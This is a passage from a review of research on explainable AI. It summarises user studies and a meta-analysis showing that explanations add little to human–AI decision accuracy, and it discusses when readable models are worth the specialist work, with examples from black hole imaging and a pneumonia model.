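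Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer or book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. A person and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve results significantly more than displaying the AI's confidence did. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers weakened the tendency to accept the AI's answer but did not improve overall accuracy.

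Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. The effects are in standard deviations of people's performance:

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against AI without explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
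| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an AI with explanations raises their accuracy by about five points, and the explanations account for roughly one of those. Even one point may be an overestimate, because the studies with the weakest methods found the largest effects. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that score features, show similar examples or describe what would change the prediction.

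The analysis covers only tasks with right and wrong answers, and most of its studies used post-hoc explanations, so it is weaker evidence about readable models. Haag also excluded studies that gave people explanations after one task to prepare them for the next. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to this kind of learning.

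The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) found a pattern similar to Bansal and colleagues'. People followed 69.9% of correct advice without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overruled 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations somewhat improved people's decisions, but there was no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

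Explanations designed to persuade may do harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.

Sometimes it is better for a person and an AI to judge a case independently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined a procedure in which they do this and a second person decides when they disagree. It was more accurate than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. With expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to the AI's advice, while the independent procedure raised accuracy by three percentage points. However, disputed cases require the second person's time.

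Explanations seem to help most when they contain something people don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, all three kinds of explanation tested helped people detect deceptive text. In the other, where people judged the sentiment of a text, explanations helped little because they gave people hardly any new information.

A description of an AI's overall logic can also help people judge their own ability. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which experts could delegate each prediction task to an AI. Those who first received such a description judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. A readable model could provide the same kind of overview.

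DARPA's researchers ran user studies with about 12,700 participants. Research teams guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest took part unsupervised. Gunning and colleagues call user studies the gold standard for assessing explanations but warn that they are easy to design badly. The programme's evaluators created a scoring system to check each study's task, participants, explanations and analysis. Gunning and colleagues also conclude that one measure will often not be enough, and that the field still needs well-established measures of whether an explanation works. *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium*, by one of DARPA's teams, reports only limited benefits from displaying fixed explanations beside answers, such as in teaching people to identify birds. Many teams in the programme got better results when users could interact with the explanations.

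### The labour of building a readable model

Even where readability improves performance, setting up a readable model takes specialist work. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe this as a trade-off between interpretability and efficiency. A readable model can often match a black box, but only if experts build a lot of their knowledge into it. For tabular data, this work usually matters more than the extra computing time.

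The philosophers of science Doboszewski and Elder ask whether astronomers need readable models. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. Its data are so sparse that many different images fit them, and analysing the data takes years. The team took until 2019 to release an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 from its 2017 data, and until 2024 to release one from its 2018 data. The telescope now observes for about a week a year, and astronomers hope to extend this to three months and eventually to the whole year. A fast black-box model could help with the backlog.

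The philosophers Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can rely on an opaque model, with little need to make it interpretable, when other methods provide independent checks on its results. Astronomers already check their images this way, trusting a feature such as the bright ring only if it appears with several imaging methods. Doboszewski and Elder are more worried about models trained on simulations of the hot plasma around a black hole. For the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, none of the simulations matched all eleven facts that astronomers had drawn from observations, and a model trained on them would have the same faults.

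The pneumonia researchers had no independent check on the asthma pattern, because their test patients had received the same treatment as the training patients. The model could therefore score a high AUC and still be dangerous. Specialist labour is easiest to justify in cases like this, where the test data has the same flaw as the training data and a mistake could kill someone. The labour required also depends on the model. A doctor can look through 56 terms and investigate the suspicious ones, whereas the researchers who built weight-sparse language models needed about a day to understand a single small circuit.
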